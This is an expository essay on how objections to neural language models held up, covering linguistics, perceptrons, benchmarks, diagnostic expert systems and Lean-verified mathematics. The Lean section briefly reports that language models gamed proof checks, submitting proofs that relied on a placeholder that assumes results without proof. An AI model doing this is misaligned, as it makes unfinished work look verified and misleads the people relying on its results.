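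Chomsky was also right that probability and grammar are different things. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain how one can still be evidence for the other. A sentence's probability depends both on how often people want to express its message and on whether they express it correctly. Suppose people talk about one moon 1,000 times for every time they talk about several, and drop the "s" from the verb once in every 100 sentences:

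| Sentence | Times it occurs |
|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 990 |
| The moon emerge | 10 |
| The moons emerge | about 1 |

The mistake "The moon emerge" is ten times as common as the correct sentence "The moons emerge", and GPT-2 did give it a higher probability. To test a model's grammar, researchers should therefore compare the probabilities of sentences with the same message, such as the first two in the table, because no single cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues confirmed their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese.

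Chomsky also had an objection that test scores can't settle. At a symposium in 2011, he complained that researchers counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as success, when science should explain why language is the way it is. Norvig replied that science has always involved accurate description as well as insight. Futrell and Mahowald, who think linguists should study language models, agree with Chomsky that the models don't replace theories of language.

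### Do children hear enough?

Chomsky also argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from that alone. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker has to move "will" to the front. A child might instead guess that the first helping verb moves, which works for simple sentences but here gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Sentences that could correct this guess make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yet from about age four and a half, children consistently form this kind of question correctly. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with some knowledge of how grammar works. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

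Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* by training small transformers on the kind and amount of language a child might encounter, mostly transcribed speech. They removed sentences that directly demonstrate the rules being tested, then measured how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

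| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | GPT-2 (40 gigabytes of web text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions, as above | 55.7% | 53.8% | 78.7% |
| Which part of a sentence a question word can come from | 68.2% | 72.2% | 95.1% |
| Who "himself" or "herself" refers to | 52.8% | 65.1% | 77.5% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 43.6% |

Every score in the first column is better than chance, so a network can learn something about these rules without built-in grammar or direct examples. But the models hardly learned Chomsky's own example, and five times as much text didn't help. Putting the missing examples back made no consistent difference either. Yang and colleagues also tried building in some help, such as attention guided by grammar trees. This improved the models' grammar in general, but not consistently on these constructions. (GPT-2 probably did badly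 on "wanna" because people rarely write it.)

The evidence counts against the claim that only innate grammar could produce this knowledge, but it supports the weaker claim that children learn much more efficiently than these networks. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) calls this efficiency the central mystery of language learning, and likens explaining it with language models to explaining how birds fly with aeroplanes.

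Developers did not need to explain how children learn language from so few words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of five, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on hundreds of thousands of times as much text. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 90% on every part of their test.

### Could networks represent structure?

In 1969 the doubts about neural networks were mathematical. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "serial" too loosely, and set out to develop a precise theory instead. They studied the perceptron, an early neural network in which each detector examines some of the inputs. A single output unit switches on if the weighted sum of the detectors' results passes a threshold.

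Suppose the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and each detector sees only one input. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The network has to satisfy four conditions:

- With neither input on, the total is 0 and the output must stay off, so t can't be below 0.
- With only the first input on, a must be greater than t.
- With only the second on, b must be greater than t.
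- With both on, the output must stay off, so a + b can't be greater than t.

If a and b are both greater than t, and t isn't negative, then a + b must be greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work, however long the perceptron is trained. The online textbook chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* gives the general theorem that a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of n inputs are on only if at least one of its detectors covers all n. Detectors that each cover a small part of a picture can't do this, even in combination.

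An extra layer solves the two-input version of the problem. One unit in it switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on if both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers added power, but there was no good way to train them. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to more layers was "sterile", and they said researchers should try to confirm or reject it.

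O'Toole (2026) called the quotation "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology" when announcing an article about it in *Quote Origin*. The theorem still holds, but the judgement was wrong because backpropagation later made it practical to train networks with many layers. Minsky and Papert had, however, labelled the judgement as intuition. The book may also get too much blame for the decline of neural networks, since Cardon and colleagues' citation data show that symbolic AI was already dominant in the early 1960s.

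By the late 1980s, networks with several layers were attracting attention. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) expected readers of the journal *Daedalus* to be astonished by how many contributors to its AI issue had written about connectionism, the neural network approach.

The same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known argument against it. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". A symbolic system explains why, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts with the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network could just as easily learn one sentence without the other, so handling both would be an accident of its training. If somebody designed a network that always handled both, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say it was merely a symbolic system running on unusual hardware.

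Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the first part of this in 2018. They trained recurrent networks on commands such as "walk twice" and "run and walk", but included "jump" only by itself. The networks almost always failed on "jump twice", much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. The transformer had to learn how to combine newly introduced words, and it then did so about as systematically as people.

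So a network can learn to combine familiar parts in new ways without a designer building in symbolic rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's design doesn't guarantee this, since it took suitable training. Their second point is harder to test. Hewitt and Manning recovered something like grammar trees from BERT's vectors, and a defender of symbols could say that BERT had become partly symbolic. But BERT would have learned from text the structure that symbolic programmers had expected to write themselves.

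### More parameters than data

Textbook statistics gave researchers another reason to distrust large networks. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, while one with too many overfits: it also learns the accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The usual advice was to choose a size in between. A network with more parameters than examples seemed certain to overfit.

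In simple cases, mathematicians can calculate what happens past that point. Suppose a program predicts a number from a weighted sum of random measurements, and has 100 examples that contain some noise. If several sets of weights fit the examples equally well, it picks the one with the smallest weights. This is the average error on new cases that comes from having learned the noise, in units of the noise itself:

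| Parameters | Error from noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

Up to 98 parameters, the table matches the textbooks. With 100 parameters and 100 examples, only one set of weights fits everything, including the noise, and those weights may have to be enormous. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the smallest ones spread the noise so thinly that it does little harm. The table doesn't include errors from patterns the program misses, and extra parameters don't automatically fix those errors.

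Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Other researchers soon found the same curve in modern networks, including transformers. The textbook warning was correct for models near the peak, but few people had studied models far beyond it.

Large language models avoid overfitting mainly because they had plenty of data, though, not because of double descent. GPT-3 trained on more tokens than it had parameters. The essayist Gwern Branwen notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it made only about half a pass through its text collection. A model that rarely sees the same passage twice has little chance to memorise the passage's incidental details.

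Gwern suggests that neural language models learn general skills, such as addition, because memorising is easier only at first, but describes the underlying questions as heavily debated.

### Tests that seemed to need understanding

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test he thought no program could pass without common sense, and in 2012 he developed it in a longer paper with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to identify what "it" refers to. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets exactly one of the two sentences right. These pairs are called Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, and they test programs on the kind of problem Bar-Hillel raised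 with the box and the pen. People usually score above 90%.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell what happened next:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six contest entries, on 60 similar pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | LSTM language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
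| November 2019 | RoBERTa, an improved BERT, with extra training on similar sentences | 90.1% |

A language model can take the test by replacing "it" with each noun in turn and choosing the more probable sentence. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without extra training on pronoun problems.

Most of the 2016 contestants used hand-built knowledge that covered only what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new ones. A later rule-based program solved 84.2% of its test problems when people translated the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when a parser translated them. Its reasoning worked well enough, but the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck limited its performance.

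Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the test, co-wrote the 2022 paper. They concluded that it was a mistake to assume a program needed common sense to pass. Some of the sentences were easier than intended, since simple word associations could solve about 14% of one standard set, and some had probably leaked into training text. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) says the original proposal didn't account for the subtle patterns neural networks could find in words.

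Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce clever tricks for one kind of sentence but no progress on understanding. He was right that a program could pass without broad common sense. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 were general language models, so their scores didn't come from a trick designed for pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test would be carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions, which chatbots now do routinely.

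The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different kind of argument in 2020. They defined meaning as a link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They asked readers to imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick, and that a model trained only on text would be in the same position.

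"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) imagined an octopus that learned language only from two islanders' messages, and predicted that it couldn't help one of them fend off a bear. Language models do give sensible advice about dangerous animals, although they have an advantage over the octopus, because the web contains far more about bears than the islanders' messages did. An appendix to the paper reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model would be able to, but GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers reliably that year.

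Their claim about meaning doesn't depend on how well a model answers, because if meaning requires a link to the world, a model trained only on text lacks it by definition. Developers have partly bypassed the question by also training models on images and on the results of running programs. The argument split the field at the time. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that he wrote a paper-length reply and had Bender read a draft to make sure he described her views fairly.

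### Why didn't experience correct them?

Researchers can disprove an argument that a system is impossible by building the system. This was unusually hard with language models, because the small models most people could afford gave little indication of what large ones would do.

Gwern's essay describes how a model's errors shrink as it learns to predict text one character at a time. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each guess. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words brings it to 3 or 4. By 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, learning a skill that any reader would notice barely changes the average. Always getting "he" and "she" right, rather than guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Someone watching only this average, called the loss, would see a smooth curve and couldn't tell which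 skills the model was learning.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the name "emergent abilities" in 2022 to skills that small models lacked and large ones had. On some tests, accuracy stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose sharply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that much of this suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right:

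| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model gets steadily better at producing correct digits, but its test score jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the sudden gains became gradual. They also used stricter scoring to make ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

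The reply is convincing about the shape of the curves, but the surprise was still reasonable. A user needs the whole answer to be right, so a rise from 3% to 77% is a real change in what the model is good for. To predict it, researchers would have had to know in advance which skill to measure and give it partial credit, which hardly anyone was doing in 2020.

Testing the idea directly meant training a very large model, which universities couldn't afford. Iz Beltagy compared such models to the Large Hadron Collider, a huge machine that physicists need for some experiments. Researchers could pay to use GPT-3, but OpenAI hadn't released the model itself. Bowman recalled in Quanta Magazine's oral history that people in the field frowned on papers about GPT-3 for a while. Some researchers dismissed these papers as "API science", meaning unreproducible research on a company's product. Anna Rogers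 considered making another benchmark for GPT-3 but decided that would be testing OpenAI's product for free.

These were reasonable objections to the papers as science, but they also discouraged academics from finding out what the model could do. Bowman said academic researchers saw the people scaling models in industry as outsiders. The two groups rarely talked, so each had little chance to learn from the other.

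Some sceptics did follow the work closely. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but objects that this doesn't establish how large a model has to be. It argues that the enthusiasts' evidence for rapid progress was mostly that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, which is only one step. That was a fair criticism, though later models provided the missing evidence.

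### Who did expect it?

Researchers measured language by prediction long before neural language models existed. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time and recorded how many guesses they needed. From this he estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter. He did not predict that a machine would learn to reason this way, but his experiment gave later researchers a human standard for comparison. In 2011 Ronan Collobert and colleagues asked whether a program could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing the small gap between n-gram models and people.

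In 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started the Hutter Prize, which pays people for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. Compression depends on prediction, because a good compressor uses one bit for a symbol it gave a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for one it gave a probability of about 1/1,000. Hutter argued that the best compressor would need to understand the text. His reasoning looks good in hindsight, but the rules limit computing power and count the size of the program, so a large language model could never win.

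The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 100 trillion for the whole brain, and he expected affordable computers to reach that level in the 2020s. His date was impressive, but he was thinking mainly of robots, and his estimate gave no reason to expect that predicting text would be the method.

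Geoffrey Hinton defended neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them. His main reason was that the brain is a neural network. This was a good reason to keep working on them, but it was no help in predicting when they would succeed, and his forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists was wrong.

Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, came closest to predicting what happened and acting on it. Sutskever had worked on large networks since the 2012 image contest, and later said that the ideas had all existed but that, besides data and compute, researchers had lacked "conviction". Amodei helped measure how fast training compute was growing and helped develop the 2020 scaling laws. The two men could therefore base their expectations on measured trends as well as conviction. According to Gwern, DeepMind had more money and computing power but expected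 to have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one.

Gwern was an early public advocate of scaling, but had doubted it at first. The idea seemed like numerology to Gwern in 2004, and before GPT-3 appeared, Gwern suspected that the gains were already slowing down. Gwern's detailed forecasts were poor even after GPT-3. In 2020, Gwern guessed that models would master WinoGrande, a larger set of Winograd-style sentences, by about 10 trillion parameters. In 2021, a model based on Google's T5, with at most 11 billion parameters, scored 91%. Extra training on such sentences helped the model, but Gwern's guess was still about a thousand times too high. When asked, Gwern knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's abilities would appear.

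In a follow-up two years later, Gwern recalled that researchers had scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, but within six months were claiming that they had expected its results.

The list of people who foresaw the change is also misleading because it includes only the winners. Doug Lenat had as much conviction about Cyc as Sutskever had about large networks, and he kept it for nearly 40 years. The backers of Japan's Fifth Generation project were confident too. If enough people commit to different methods, one group will look far-sighted whatever happens. OpenAI's early spending is better evidence of foresight than anyone's recollections, because the company spent the money before it knew the result, but it shows only that its leaders thought scaling was worth a bet. A one-in-five chance of success might have justified the cost of training GPT-3.

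## What do hand-built rules and symbols still do?

In 1984, the year Lenat began Cyc, computer scientists at Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain, an expert system that suggests diagnoses. The hospital has kept improving it, and in a 2025 contest it did slightly better than two language models.

DXplain uses thousands of disease profiles that people compiled. Each profile lists the findings associated with a disease and gives numbers for how often patients with the disease have each finding and how strongly that finding suggests the disease. When a doctor enters a patient's findings, the program ranks the diseases that fit.

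*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. The cases were real but unpublished, so the answers were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. A system got credit if its top 25 diagnoses included the right one.

| System | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
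|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 58% | 39% |

DXplain beat ChatGPT by three cases when laboratory results were included and by five when they weren't. The hospital group's own announcement, Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, reports that the results weren't statistically significant. The researchers work at the institution that built DXplain, and the language models dated from 2023 and 2024, so they were already old when the study came out. The language models listed the right diagnosis in six of nine cases that DXplain missed, which suggests that a doctor might do best using both.

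An earlier test, cited in *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists*, had a similar result. Isabel Pro, another program built for diagnosis, found the right answer in 87.1% of 201 cases, and ChatGPT-4 in 82.1%.

Later studies tested newer language models, but not against an expert system. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes an April 2026 study that gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, starting with little more than the patient's age, sex and symptoms. Given all the information, every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of the possibilities worth testing for.

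Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the researchers switched off web search and reasoning, which probably lowered the scores. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the cases in training, which would have raised the scores.

Microsoft's results from October 2026 look very different. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, which has language models act as a panel of doctors. The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as the answers arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases. Doctors reached it in 36% with reference materials and 22%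 without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The doctors were generalists working alone, while hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. The patients were simulated, so the results don't show whether the system would make real patients healthier. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of doctors.

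MAI-DxO's 83% and DXplain's 72% aren't comparable, because the cases were different and MAI-DxO had to choose its own tests and couldn't score by listing the correct diagnosis among 25. A 2026 system would probably beat DXplain, given how much language models have improved since GPT-4, but none of these studies tested this.

People also designed MAI-DxO's panel and the procedure it follows, so the system is not purely learned. Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases* (in Ukrainian), reports that much of the improvement came from stronger language models and that the procedure added to it.

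### Jobs where the rule is the answer

Hand-written rules are least likely to be replaced in areas where people invented the rules, such as tax. Suppose a country charges no tax on the first 10,000 of income and 20% on the rest. A program with that rule charges 3,000 on an income of 25,000, and it gets every other income right too. A network trained on old tax returns might come very close to 3,000, but a tax bill has to be exact. If parliament raises the rate to 22%, a programmer changes one number, while the network would need examples of returns filed under the new rate, which don't exist yet.

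Banks and insurers use rules in the same way to check applications against policies they set themselves, such as a bank's lending limit. This market kept some of the old expert system companies in business.

Databases of facts have also lasted. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, stores statements such as "Kenya, capital, Nairobi" for more than 100 million people, places and other things. It is much less ambitious than Cyc, since it leaves most of the reasoning to whoever uses the facts. A language model with a search tool can look up facts there instead of relying on its parameters, and an editor can correct a wrong entry in a minute.

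### How a language model works with a proof checker

Language models have given proof checkers, an old symbolic technology, a much larger role. These programs, such as Lean, test whether each step of a mathematical argument follows from fixed axioms and rules. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, only a carefully written core, the kernel, needs to be trustworthy. The software that helps people find proofs can have many faults, because the kernel should reject any invalid proof that software produces.

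Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal statement is that if a = 2m and b = 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, then some whole number k satisfies

a + b = 2k.

The language model has to find k. If it proposes k = mn, the proof fails, and the model can read Lean's error message and try again. If it proposes k = m + n, the kernel confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The check is mechanical, and it doesn't matter whether the model found k by reasoning or by luck. Hard theorems take thousands of such choices, and a person or a language model can make them by any method as long as every step passes.

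The largest example so far is a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude translated a simplified version of Wiles's argument into Lean in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Lean's main library of mathematics, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. One Anthropic researcher gave occasional instructions about what to do next.

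Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem, and the initial work was expected to take years. In his blog post about the news, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated Anthropic on completing the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise.

This was knowledge engineering, the slow and expensive work behind Cyc and Project Halo's chemistry textbook. Claude did the equivalent for a very difficult piece of mathematics in less than two weeks. Mathematics has an advantage over chemistry or common sense, though, because Lean can reject a bad translation of a proof step, and no proof checker can verify a common-sense claim in Cyc, such as that doctors are rarely plumbers.

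Lean's kernel also can't check whether a statement expresses the intended theorem, so a valid proof may establish a different one, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something else.

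*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects cases where this went wrong. For one 2025 collection of problems, language models wrote Lean versions that Lean accepted, but automatic filters rejected most of them because they changed the problem's meaning, and experts then found more errors. Models can also take shortcuts. An audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled in Lean because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result without proof.

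For Fermat's theorem the match was easy to confirm, because Lean's library already had an accepted statement of the theorem and a program compared the two. New results are harder. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes how the work was checked, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the view of a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Between them they show who did what:

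| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Finding the results | An internal version of Claude |
| Checking the proofs of the formal statements | Lean |
| Comparing those statements with the papers | AI models |
| Judging what the results mean for encryption in use | Cryptographers, with some help from AI models |

The main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain lattices. The number of operations it needs grows surprisingly slowly as one measure of the lattices' size increases. Current encryption standards fix that measure at 256 and add components to increase security. Even against their weakest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than the best known attacks.

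The theorem is true, and the standards are still unbroken. Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of machine-checked proof, complained in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that news coverage described the work as cracking advanced encryption. He also warned that a correct formal proof may not match every claim in a paper.

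DeMillo and two colleagues had argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because people read it, doubt it, teach it and use it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) accepts that this social process matters but argues that its focus shifted in a way the three didn't expect. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem in 1976, people asked whether they could trust the program. By 2026 most trusted the kernel, and the debate had moved to whether the formal statement was the right one.

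### Is symbolic AI coming back?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone, sees systems like these as neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that leading language models did better on some tests when they could write and run code. Code is made of explicit symbols and rules, which the computer follows exactly. In his view, developers have quietly returned to an approach that many neural network researchers said they didn't need.

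The opposing view is that a language model uses these tools the way people do. An accountant makes fewer mistakes with a spreadsheet, but that doesn't mean the accountant's brain is partly a spreadsheet. The network still controls when the tool is used, what input it gets and how the result is interpreted.

Both descriptions fit the Fermat proof. The first attempts failed because the copies of Claude lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The copies succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that kept an explicit map of which theorems depended on which others. Anthropic also reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas when it works on new mathematics. Symbols therefore helped with finding the proof as well as checking it, and their role in finding it is the better evidence for Marcus's view.

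Claude, a general-purpose language model, wrote the 13 million lines itself. In an expert system, people wrote the knowledge and a symbolic engine did the reasoning. Here, Claude had learned the mathematics and worked out how to express it, while the symbolic program provided strict rules and a library of earlier results.

Some of the disagreement is about what to call such a system, which no experiment can settle. Experiments can test whether developers will have to build symbolic reasoning into the network's design or can keep training general networks and giving them tools. If tools are enough, models should keep improving with better training, without new symbolic parts inside them. That is roughly what has happened so far. The evidence strongly supports the claim that AI systems benefit from explicit symbols, but it gives much less support to the older claim that a network can't reason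 well unless someone builds symbols into it.

Lenat and Marcus wanted a closer partnership. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), they listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning and weighing arguments for and against a conclusion. They thought language models were weak at many of these and that Cyc was stronger. They suggested joining the two in several ways:

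- Cyc could check a language model's answers against its own knowledge and reject the ones that contradicted it.
- Cyc could work out a huge number of true statements, which developers could add to a language model's training text.
- A language model could propose new facts for Cyc and translate ordinary English into Cyc's formal language.

The last idea directly addresses the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and the Fermat proof shows that language models can now write enormous amounts of formal notation. DXplain's developers plan a smaller version, in which a language model picks out the findings in a doctor's notes and passes them to DXplain.

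But Lenat and Marcus described a design and didn't test it. As with Lean, somebody using a combined system would also have to check whether the formal version matches the English. This problem would be worse for Cyc, because many of its statements have exceptions. If a language model generates the statement that a table is still useful after someone saws it in half, Cyc might reject it. The rejection could be correct, but it would be a mistake if someone had turned the table into two shelves.

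### Reading, checking and correcting a system

MYCIN could print the rule behind each of its questions, and anyone who disagreed with that rule could change it. Nobody can inspect and edit a language model this way, so people who want to predict its behavior have to test it or trace its internal calculations, which often doesn't reveal much.

The difference matters most for cases that haven't come up yet. A programmer who reads the tax rule above can be sure how it treats every possible income. Testing a model can't give that assurance. If a model makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard, which would mean about 3,000 mistakes in a million uses. The calculation only works if the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when people can type anything.

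Correcting a mistake is harder too. A fact in a language model isn't stored in one place where somebody can replace it, and further training may change other behaviour. Researchers have developed ways to edit individual facts by changing selected parameters. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether such edits carried over to related facts. For instance, if an edit changes who someone's father is, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. The editing methods often failed to do this consistently, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

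That result also shows what users have gained. A bank employee who could never have programmed an expert system can tell a language model in plain English to follow a new policy, and it usually will. The instruction is as readable as any rule, but nothing guarantees that the model will apply it every time.

Readable rules never guaranteed predictable behaviour either. Suppose one rule in a bank's program approves anyone who has been a customer for ten years, and another rejects anyone who has missed two payments. Both rules are clear, but what happens to a customer of 12 years who has missed two payments depends on which rule the program runs first, or on a third rule about priorities. XCON's endless loops came from the same kind of conflict between sensible rules.

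Even Lean's small, heavily examined kernel has had faults. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a hostile paper that DeMillo's blog has promoted, recounts what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". Automated tools and AI agents found errors that let Lean accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a number sequence. The paper argues that an undetected fault could affect every later proof that relies on a bad one.

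Separately written checkers reduce that danger, because an invalid proof would have to get past all of them. Programmers can also find, explain and repair a fault in a kernel, then recheck all the old proofs. They have no comparable way to repair a language model that sometimes gets a sum wrong.

Readable steps can be much less useful when there are very many of them. Every line of the Fermat proof is open to inspection, but reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 15 months. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand, and published a written walk-through alongside the code.
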